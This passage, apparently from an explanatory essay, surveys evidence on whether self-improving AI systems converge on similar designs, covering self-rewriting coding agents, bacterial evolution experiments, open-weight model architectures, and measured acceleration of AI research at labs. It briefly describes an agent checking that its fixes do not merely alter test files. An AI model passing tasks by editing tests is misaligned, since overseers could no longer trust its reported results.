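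After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the 200 tasks, up from 20% at the start. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best score in the archive rose in steps, but two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether scores would have kept rising in a longer run.

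They also tried weaker versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the one that bears on recursion. When the first agent made every change, instead of its improved successors, the gains tapered off early. The improved agents were probably also better at making improvements, but the comparison may be between single runs, so it is not strong evidence.

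The second and fourth rows suggest that the outcome depends on the search as well as the seed. Two systems with the same first agent, models and tests can stop at quite different levels if one discards its apparent failures.

### One line of descent

The published code for the best SWE-bench agent includes these changes, in order:

1. The agent checks whether its proposed fix is empty or alters only test files. If so, it starts again, up to three attempts in all.
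2. The editing tool can show a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
3. The tool replaces one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file, and refuses if that text appears more than once.
4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and carries on.
5. The agent aims for three valid fixes instead of one, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks the best.
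6. Later attempts see the earlier fixes and their test results, and a language model chooses between fixes only when the best test scores are tied.

The order of the changes matters because the fifth reuses the loop of repeated attempts from the first, and the sixth extends the fifth. A line of agents without that loop might have arrived at several candidate fixes by another route, or not at all. The seed also influenced the later changes, since the fifth used a function for breaking ties between solutions that the agent's main file already imported before the first change.

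The third change has a different origin. Anthropic had already published an editing tool for Claude, the model that wrote these changes, with a command for replacing exact text. The agent's new tool uses the same names for the command, the old and new text, and the range of lines. The agent had in effect reinvented a tool that people had designed, and the model probably knew the names from its training. Another run with the same model might well produce the same tool, but the reason would be that both runs drew on the same source, as the two compiler teams did when they ended up with one file.

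### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that scores well doesn't necessarily produce successful descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, use to choose parent agents. They found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 between these scores and the success of the agents' later descendants.

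Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 2 and 1, while agent B passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 7. A's family has passed 9 of 30 tests and B's has passed 17, so the system will usually pick B as the next parent, even though A itself scored higher. The pooled score's correlation with later success was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other.

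As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents rewrite their scaffolds while the model and the search rule stay fixed. The new system tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop poor ones early. With GPT-5 mini on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, its agents' score rose from about 40% to 56.7%, while the two older methods reached 53.3% and 50%. Those differences are only two and four tasks, but the new system also used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

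Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true value of every agent's future descendants could imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each rewrite uses an equal amount of resources and that proofs use none. Even then, the Gödel machine is optimal only for the benchmark that defines its utility.

In these systems a fixed, human-written procedure still decides which agent to modify. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, also from 2026, lets the system edit the procedure that does the modifying, and that it has improved performance in more than one domain. This makes convergence harder to argue for, because if two systems have rewritten their procedures differently, one may still be able to improve a design at which the other stops.

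Letting a model redesign its improvement process doesn't always help. In another 2026 experiment, by Xue and Yang, a model designed this process as it went along. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) report in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that this worked better than ready-made procedures with a strong model, but worse with one of medium strength.

### Whether separate runs find the same design

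The most direct evidence from repeated runs is a short appendix paragraph in which Zhang and colleagues report running the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot. The average score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 19, 21 and 21 on a 50-task sample. The runs reached a similar level, but they shared a seed, a set of models, a benchmark and a search rule, so this was about the easiest possible test of convergence. The researchers compared the agents' scores but not their code, so the three agents could have been nearly identical or had little in common.

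Other results in the same work suggest that designs can differ. Agents that tried to build the same feature, a more precise editing tool, implemented it in very different ways, and some versions worked much better than others.

OpenHands, a human-written agent, solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model, compared with 50% for the self-improved agent. With 200 tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of several points, so the two are about equal. The model might have been close to its limit in both scaffolds, or the similar scores might be a coincidence.

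What happens with different models is more revealing. Zhang and colleagues took the first agent and the final SWE-bench agent and swapped the model inside them:

| Model | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The three models looked about equally able in the simple scaffold. The improved scaffold helped all of them but widened the gaps between them to as much as 26.5 points, and the model that had scored lowest now scored highest.

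Results from the best Polyglot agent are evidence against a single best design. Its changes raised the score of o3-mini, the model used to test it during the run, from 14.2% to 30.7%. With the two Claude models, the same changes added only 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three exercises each. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvements generalise, but gains this small are weak support. Perhaps the changes mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the original tools and the Claude models did not. If so, systems built on different models might end up with different scaffolds.

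A formal model shows what it would take for every run to end at the same program. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, considers a finite set of programs, each of which proposes others with fixed probabilities. The system moves to a proposed program only if its score is better. One small example has four programs, and p₁ is the target:

- p₂ proposes p₁ three times in four, and otherwise p₃.
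- p₃ proposes all four equally often.
- p₄ proposes p₂ 58% of the time, and otherwise itself.

The score is the expected number of steps to the target, which is 1.33 for p₂, 2.67 for p₃ and 3.06 for p₄. Wherever the system starts, it ends at p₁. In a larger simulation with about a million programs, all 100 runs reached the target.

The result depends on the score. Suppose the system used an ordinary coding test instead, and p₄ did better on it than p₂. A system that started at p₄ would then reject p₂, the only other program it can propose, and stay at p₄. A system that started at p₃ could still reach p₁. Wang's score avoids this problem because it includes the distance to the target, but calculating it takes longer than checking every program in the set.

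A proper experiment on real agents would vary the starting point. Researchers could take three seed agents with different designs and three language models from different developers, and run each of the nine combinations five times on the same tasks. People who did not know which run an agent came from would list its features. If one agent had five features, another had four and they shared three, the overlap would be three out of six distinct features, or 0.5. If designs converge, agents from different seeds should share more features as the runs go on. If the overlap rises only between agents that use the same model, the likely cause is ideas already in the model.

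The experiment needs one more control, in which each model lists its ideas for improving a coding agent without testing them. If the lists already overlap as much as the final agents do, self-improvement has not increased the agreement. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's costs, 45 runs on SWE-bench would come to about $1 million. Polyglot would be far cheaper, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 there, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

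### When improvement stops

Chen and colleagues divide self-improvement into a bounded kind, in which a system tries to do better on a fixed external test, and an open-ended kind, in which it may also change the test. They call the bounded kind convergent, meaning only that a single run settles down, and the open-ended kind divergent in principle. Nearly all the work they survey is bounded.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a simple account of when a run must settle. Let V₀ be the quality at the start, B a ceiling that quality cannot pass, and ηₜ the gain in round t. Then

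η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If an agent starts at 20% and the ceiling is 60%, at most eight rounds can add 5 points each, so if the gains never stop, they must shrink towards zero, as in Majumdar's series of systems. If every round adds at least some fixed amount, however small, quality rises without limit.

They conclude from this that an agent can avoid levelling off only if its gains stay above a floor. That is true of steady growth, but an agent whose gains were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would slow down for ever without having a ceiling.

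The theory becomes more specific for agents whose language model never changes, but it then needs two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state but do not prove. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can make. For example, an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation can then check fixes that it could not check before. The second is that every model has a ceiling that no scaffold it could build would let it pass. If both assumptions hold, an agent with a frozen model must eventually stop improving, though its progress may speed up at times before then.

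The second assumption is more doubtful. A scaffold is a program in a general-purpose language, so with enough computing power an agent could use its scaffold to train a new model and hand the work to it. The assumption is more plausible for an agent with a limited budget that can only rearrange tools and instructions. Even then, two agents with the same model would share a ceiling, but the theory doesn't imply that both would reach it.

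The evidence for the theory is thin. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved change to the next, but the same happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, when people wrote the code. People who level off within a session have not necessarily reached a ceiling, so the pattern doesn't show that the AI agents had. The researchers propose a better test but have not run it. It would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and check whether the agent can solve tasks it never solved before, however many tries it had.

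Their data do suggest that agents built on related models fail at some of the same tasks. The 30 agents they compared used two Claude models and three kinds of feedback, and in every round there was at least one task that none of them solved.

An agent may also stop because nobody can tell that the next version is better. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a gate that accepts a new scaffold only if it clearly helps on failed tasks and changes little on tasks that the agent already does well. Let J be the share of tasks that the agent solves, δ the average change that the gate tolerates on the tasks it already solves, and ε the total measurement error. If every task is simply passed or failed, their condition for the gate to accept anything at all becomes

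J < (1 − ε) / (1 + δ).

With δ at 5% and ε at 3%, the agent cannot improve further once it solves about 92.4% of its tasks. With both at 1%, the limit is about 98%. Better versions may exist in either case, but the gate rejects small gains because it must allow for the possibility that the full tolerated change is a loss. Cai and colleagues show that a gate that measures each candidate's actual losses can let the agent improve further, though reliably confirming smaller gains can take more testing.

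The score at which an agent levels off may therefore reflect its gate rather than the limit of its model. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a real improvement leaves the agent unable to generate any further acceptable change. An agent that rejected that improvement might have improved more in the end.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have run the kind of experiment that is missing for coding agents, with repeated runs from identical seeds and a record of every design. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. His laboratory and its successor have since moved 1% of each population to fresh liquid every day, apart from some interruptions. The liquid contains a little glucose, and the population grows a hundredfold in it, which takes between six and seven generations. The populations never mix. The researchers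 freeze samples at regular intervals so they can revive the ancestors and compete them against their descendants.

Fitness in this experiment means growth rate in direct competition with the ancestor. All twelve populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly, and the differences between them stayed small compared with the total gain. By generation 50,000, average fitness was about 1.7 times the ancestor's.

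In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether the curve was approaching a ceiling. They compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations:

- With a ceiling: w = 1 + at/(t + b), which approaches 1 + a.
- Without a ceiling: w = (1 + bt)^a, a power law.

The power law fitted better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later measurements well, while the formula with a ceiling predicted values that were too low. Under the fitted power law, each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.25. The gain per generation shrinks towards zero but fitness has no upper limit, an in-between case that the theory of coding agents leaves out. Physics must limit how fast a cell can divide, so the formula cannot hold for ever. Still, someone could easily mistake such slow growth for a ceiling.

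The populations' genes changed in partly similar ways. All twelve lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, through deletions in the same group of genes. By generation 20,000 all twelve also had mutations in *pykF* and *nadR*, two genes involved in metabolism. The mutations were usually at different points in the gene from one population to another, much as two programmers might fix the same function with different code. About half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

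The liquid contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one population evolved the ability to do so, and the population grew several times larger on the extra food. None of the other populations has evolved this ability. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again. Some ancestors from after about generation 20,000 also evolved the ability, but none of the earlier ones did. An earlier mutation had apparently made the step more likely, just as the loop of repeated attempts prepared the way for the coding agent's later changes.

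The step is more likely than that history suggests. In 2016 another team kept *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured cells able to use citrate, and the ability appeared repeatedly, sometimes within 100 generations. Whether separate lines evolve the same innovation can therefore depend on how strongly the environment favours it.

All twelve populations had practically the same ancestor, so they cannot show whether different seeds converge. Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues came closer to testing this in an earlier experiment. After 2,000 generations on glucose, they moved bacteria from each population to maltose, another sugar, on which their fitness differed widely. After 1,000 generations on maltose, most of the differences in fitness had disappeared, so the bacteria had converged in level. Traces of their history remained in cell size, which mattered less for growth and which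 selection hardly affected.

Bacteria are a loose comparison for self-improving AI. Their mutations are random, while the changes a language model proposes are more likely to work than random ones, so coding agents may repeat one another's designs more often than bacteria do. The bacteria also evolved in a simple, constant environment that tested millions of cells a day, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 agents on tasks from a few software projects. Hyperagents can also redesign the process that improves them, which the bacteria did not do apart from changes such as a higher mutation rate.

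## Designs and ability at the leading AI companies

Self-improving coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine leave the language model inside them unchanged, but the leading AI companies now use their models to help build new ones. Because several companies are doing this at once, the industry of 2026 is a partial test of convergence. The test is partial because people still direct the work and because the companies are not isolated from one another. They read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff.

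### Five published designs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the designs of their best models secret. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer, but outsiders cannot check how closely the three companies' designs match. Any detailed comparison has to use open-weight models, which anyone can download along with a file that describes their architecture.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately.

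In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion, or about 3%, on any one token. Running a very large model this way takes relatively little compute for its size.

Normalisation stops the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides each list of numbers by the square root of the average of their squares. For the list (1, 7), the average of the squares is 25, so RMSNorm divides both numbers by 5 to get (0.2, 1.4).

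Position encoding gives the network information about the order of tokens. The usual method, rotary encoding, treats pairs of numbers as points on a plane and rotates them by an angle θ for each position in the text. Tokens at positions m and n rotate by mθ and nθ, so their positions affect the comparison between them only through the difference, (m − n)θ. The encoding therefore treats two words three tokens apart the same way at the start of a text as a thousand tokens later.

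Attention becomes expensive in long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion such pairs. Designers have several ways to reduce the cost:

- A layer can reach back only 4,096 tokens, which leaves about 0.4 billion pairs.
- It can make a cheap first pass that selects a limited number of earlier tokens for full comparison. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, introduced a version that selects 2,048.
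- It can store each token in compressed form, which saves memory but leaves the number of pairs unchanged.
- It can replace the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size and update the summary after each token.

*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten architectures from January and February 2026. The table covers five of the larger models from those months and leaves out the extra expert that some of them apply to every token.

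| Model | Parameters (total, active) | Experts (total, active) | Attention | RMSNorm | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 400 billion, 13 billion | 256, 4 | Short-range in three layers out of four | Before and after each step | Short-range layers only |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 384, 8 | All earlier tokens, compressed | Before each step | All layers |
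| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 billion, 40 billion | 256, 8 | Selected earlier tokens, compressed | Before each step | All layers |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 230 billion, 10 billion | 256, 8 | All earlier tokens | Before each step | All layers |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 397 billion, 17 billion | 512, 10 | Running summary in three layers out of four | Before each step | Full-attention layers only |

All five models use mixture-of-experts layers, RMSNorm and rotary encoding, and use between 3% and 6% of their parameters on each token. But no two have the same attention design. For example, Trinity leaves rotary encoding out of the layers that attend to all earlier tokens, while Qwen uses it only in those layers.

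Designs are becoming more alike in some components and more varied in others. In July 2024 the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts and uses every parameter on every token. Large open models without experts have since become rare. Over the same period, attention has become more varied. MiniMax used a running summary in seven layers out of eight in January 2025 but returned to full attention later that year. Its engineers said that the running summary, which takes less computation, had seemed just as good on standard tests of small models, and that its weakness in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. Alibaba adopted a running summary at about the time MiniMax gave it up.

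These differences have had no obvious effect on ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, GLM-5 146.6 and Qwen 3.5 146.1, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gaps between them. Like Stockfish and Leela, these models have different architectures but about equal ability. But the three companies also used different data and amounts of computing power, so a better design could be making up for worse data.

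### What automated search has found

To isolate the effect of design, researchers have to train many architectures on the same data in the same way. In neural architecture search, a program proposes designs, trains each briefly, and uses their scores to decide what to try next.

In *NAS-Bench-101* (2019), Chris Ying and colleagues tested every design in a set of about 423,000 small image networks. They built the networks from a few basic operations and trained each one three times to sort pictures into ten classes. Most of the networks classified more than 90% of the test pictures correctly. The best scored 94.3%, and a network modelled on the human-designed ResNet scored 93.1%. Many different designs came close to the best, but the researchers had fixed the overall skeleton, which ruled out the most radical alternatives.

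When many designs perform about equally well, a clever search has little advantage over a random one. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that a simple form of random search did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method for finding neural network designs. Large changes in a language model's shape can also have little effect on its performance. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model with 6 very wide layers to one with 48 narrower layers and found that their prediction errors differed by less than 3%.

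Searches also tend to stay near their starting point. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google let an evolutionary search alter the basic operations of a transformer. The most useful discoveries were two small changes, and the winning design was still a transformer. In 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues had language models run the whole search, proposing designs, writing the code and analysing the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 designs that beat its human-made starting point, an early relative of the running summary in Qwen 3.5. The best of them relied mainly on familiar components.

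Automated search has found many good designs, whereas Yampolskiy's argument requires a single best one. But most of the evidence comes from small networks. Yi Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that the ranking of architectures can change as models grow, and MiniMax found the same with its attention mechanism. Designs that perform equally well at small scale may perform differently at larger scale, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of trillion-parameter models to check.

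### Why the designs are alike

Companies adopted the transformer from published research, whereas we might expect separate teams to discover it independently if it were simply the best design. Google researchers published the papers that introduced the transformer and the modern mixture-of-experts layer in 2017. RMSNorm followed in 2019 and rotary encoding in 2021, and companies adopted each of them after publication. Self-improvement can't have caused these similarities, because people invented the shared components well before AI systems did much research.

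Some shared details are so arbitrary that only copying can explain them. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) both have 61 layers and represent each token with 7,168 numbers. No theory favors those values, and Moonshot acknowledges in its report that it followed DeepSeek's design. GLM-5 also uses attention methods that DeepSeek had published. The essay *Convergence* (2026) describes how such improvements accumulate into a "default stack", with contributions from universities, small start-ups and open-source developers as well as the large companies.

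Designs spread through publication, but a component that many companies keep using is probably also hard to improve on under present conditions, because companies test new components before spending huge sums on a training run.

One of those conditions is the chips. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. One of her examples is neural networks, which were held back by unsuitable hardware. In 2012 Google needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

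Graphics chips are very fast at multiplying large tables of numbers. *Convergence* points out that a transformer suits them because it can process a whole sequence at once during training, while older designs had to wait for each token's result before starting on the next. If design X needs half as much arithmetic as design Y but uses only 10% of a chip's capacity, compared with 40% for Y, then X takes twice as long to train (0.5/0.1 = 5 units of time, against 1/0.4 = 2.5), though it might train faster than Y on another chip.

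The running summary in Qwen 3.5 has this kind of history. Imanol Schlag and colleagues proposed an early version in 2021, but it processed tokens one at a time. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found how to express the calculation as large multiplications, and the method became practical for big models only after that.

*Convergence* argues that chips cannot be the whole explanation, because investors have put a lot of money into alternative hardware and everyone in the market wants a cheaper successor to the transformer, yet nothing has replaced it. This is some evidence, but less than the essay suggests, because new chips have to run existing models to find buyers, so their designers also have a reason to make them good at transformers. Even Google's chips, which differ from graphics chips in many ways, specialise in multiplying tables of numbers.

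Staff movement probably matters most at the companies that publish least. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper eventually left Google, one of them for OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. An engineer who changes jobs knows which ideas failed as well as which succeeded, and researchers rarely publish failures. Nobody has measured how much of the similarity between the companies' systems comes from staff movement.

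Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, can explain why models have similar ability and habits of speech. It can't explain similar architectures, because outputs do not reveal how many layers or experts produced them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used the outputs of R1, a mixture-of-experts model, to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which did not use that design, and they became much better at mathematics. Companies also distill rivals' models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

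Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- To test the effect of hardware, researchers could rank the same designs once by accuracy for a given amount of arithmetic and once by accuracy for a given training time, on several kinds of chip. If the order depends on the chip, hardware is choosing among the designs.
- To test the effect of papers and staff, an auditor with access to the secret designs could record when each company adopted each component. Adoption soon after a paper suggests reading, and adoption soon after a hire but before any paper suggests that the employee brought the idea along.
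- To test for distillation, researchers could check whether a model shares a particular rival's unusual mistakes more than it shares those of other equally able models.
- To test whether there is one best solution, an architecture search would have to start from several unrelated designs, none of them a transformer, and arrive at the same place each time.

The last experiment comes closest to the question about self-improving systems. It is also the hardest to do properly, because a language model that proposes designs has already been trained on the transformer paper, so its proposals are not independent of that design.

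### Gaps in ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he finds when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on a long-running index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

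The gap has no clear trend. On release, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. After each release, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 within a month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI once estimated an average lag of three months on its index, and later four months for the period from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in cybersecurity than on the general index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public questions and 8–10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions,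 deliberately or by accident.

Over a longer period, open models have caught up a great deal. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on the benchmarks of their time, with the best result in each period set to 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5.

The leading closed companies have stayed close together while all of them improved. These are Epoch AI's scores for one model from each company in the spring or early summer of 2025 and one from early 2026:

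| Company | 2025 model | Score | 2026 model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 147.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |

The gap between the top and bottom companies went from 3.9 points to 3.2, a change well within the uncertainty, while their scores rose by 10 to 13 points. If the companies were close together because they had reached a ceiling, their scores would have stopped rising. Scores also kept rising on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best closed model had reached at least 323 points by June 2026 and 368 by December.

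Similar spending could produce this pattern without any ceiling. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of points, a company that spends 20% more than its rival leads by only about a quarter of that number. Imitation would also keep the companies close, since a follower can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be useless.

A test can create an apparent ceiling of its own. Epoch's index assumes that a model with capability C gets a share of about

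1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

of the questions right on a test of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Take two models that are one unit of capability apart, with a = 1. If they are 2 and 3 units above the difficulty of the test, they score 88% and 95%. If they are 7 and 8 units above it, they score 99.91% and 99.97%, and nobody could tell them apart. Epoch reduces the problem by combining easy and hard tests, but the index still needs some tests that the best models fail.

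The gap between open and closed models may not close, even if it keeps shrinking. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. That is unlikely, because open models improve quickly partly by following closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also train models directly on feedback from their users, which may give them an advantage that others can't easily copy.

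### How much research the models do

By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and planning at that level made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

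In a second report in November, OpenAI counted only tasks that agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work: from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise in success does not measure ability alone. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success would rise even with the same model.

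METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. They estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

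Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. Other ways of analysing the data put the pace anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean, if the contributions add up, that AI raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 1.9 times. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

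Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that many of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

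If the leader's progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability. When the leader gains 5 points a month, a rival three months behind trails by 15 points. When the leader gains 10 points a month, the same three-month lag amounts to 30 points. Any claim that companies are converging in level therefore has to be checked against both the lag in time and the gap in ability.

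### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The futurist and author Ramez Naam doubts that AI's help with research will lead to runaway growth. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

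A simple series shows what is at stake. Suppose an improvement of size 1 helps researchers make a further improvement of size g, which leads to another of size g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

If feedback is 5–10 times too weak to sustain itself, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would add only 11–25% to whatever people achieved by other means. At g = 1, each improvement produces another of the same size, so the total has no limit. Improvement would then stop only if g fell as the systems got better.

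Naam published his argument in September, when he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, is the best evidence against that part of his case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the two could disagree because someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, while the unreleased models are evidence of a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz also stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

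Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, g_C + g_A.
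2. If g_C stays the same and the total doubles, the growth rate of efficiency has to become 2g_A + g_C. That is 3 times its old value if the two rates were equal, and 2.5 times if compute grew half as fast as efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2–3.
3. Efficiency comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be 4–9 times as productive.
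4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the current requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the estimate, though people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. The third step of the estimate is also sensitive to labour's assumed share of the result. If that share were two thirds instead of half, a threefold rise in output would need only about a fivefold gain in productivity.

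Cotra's calculation relies on the same diminishing returns as Naam's argument, so it is less of a refutation than it first appears. In the calculation, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress. Cotra would reply that labour is now growing fast enough to make up for this, and that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The models may also be weakest at the part of research that matters most for new designs. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could build the experiments but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. Salvaggio adds that a company's agents are copies of the same trained model and so lack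 the variety that improvement needs. If so, handing research to AI could narrow the range of designs each company tries, but different companies' designs would grow more alike only if their models had the same preferences.

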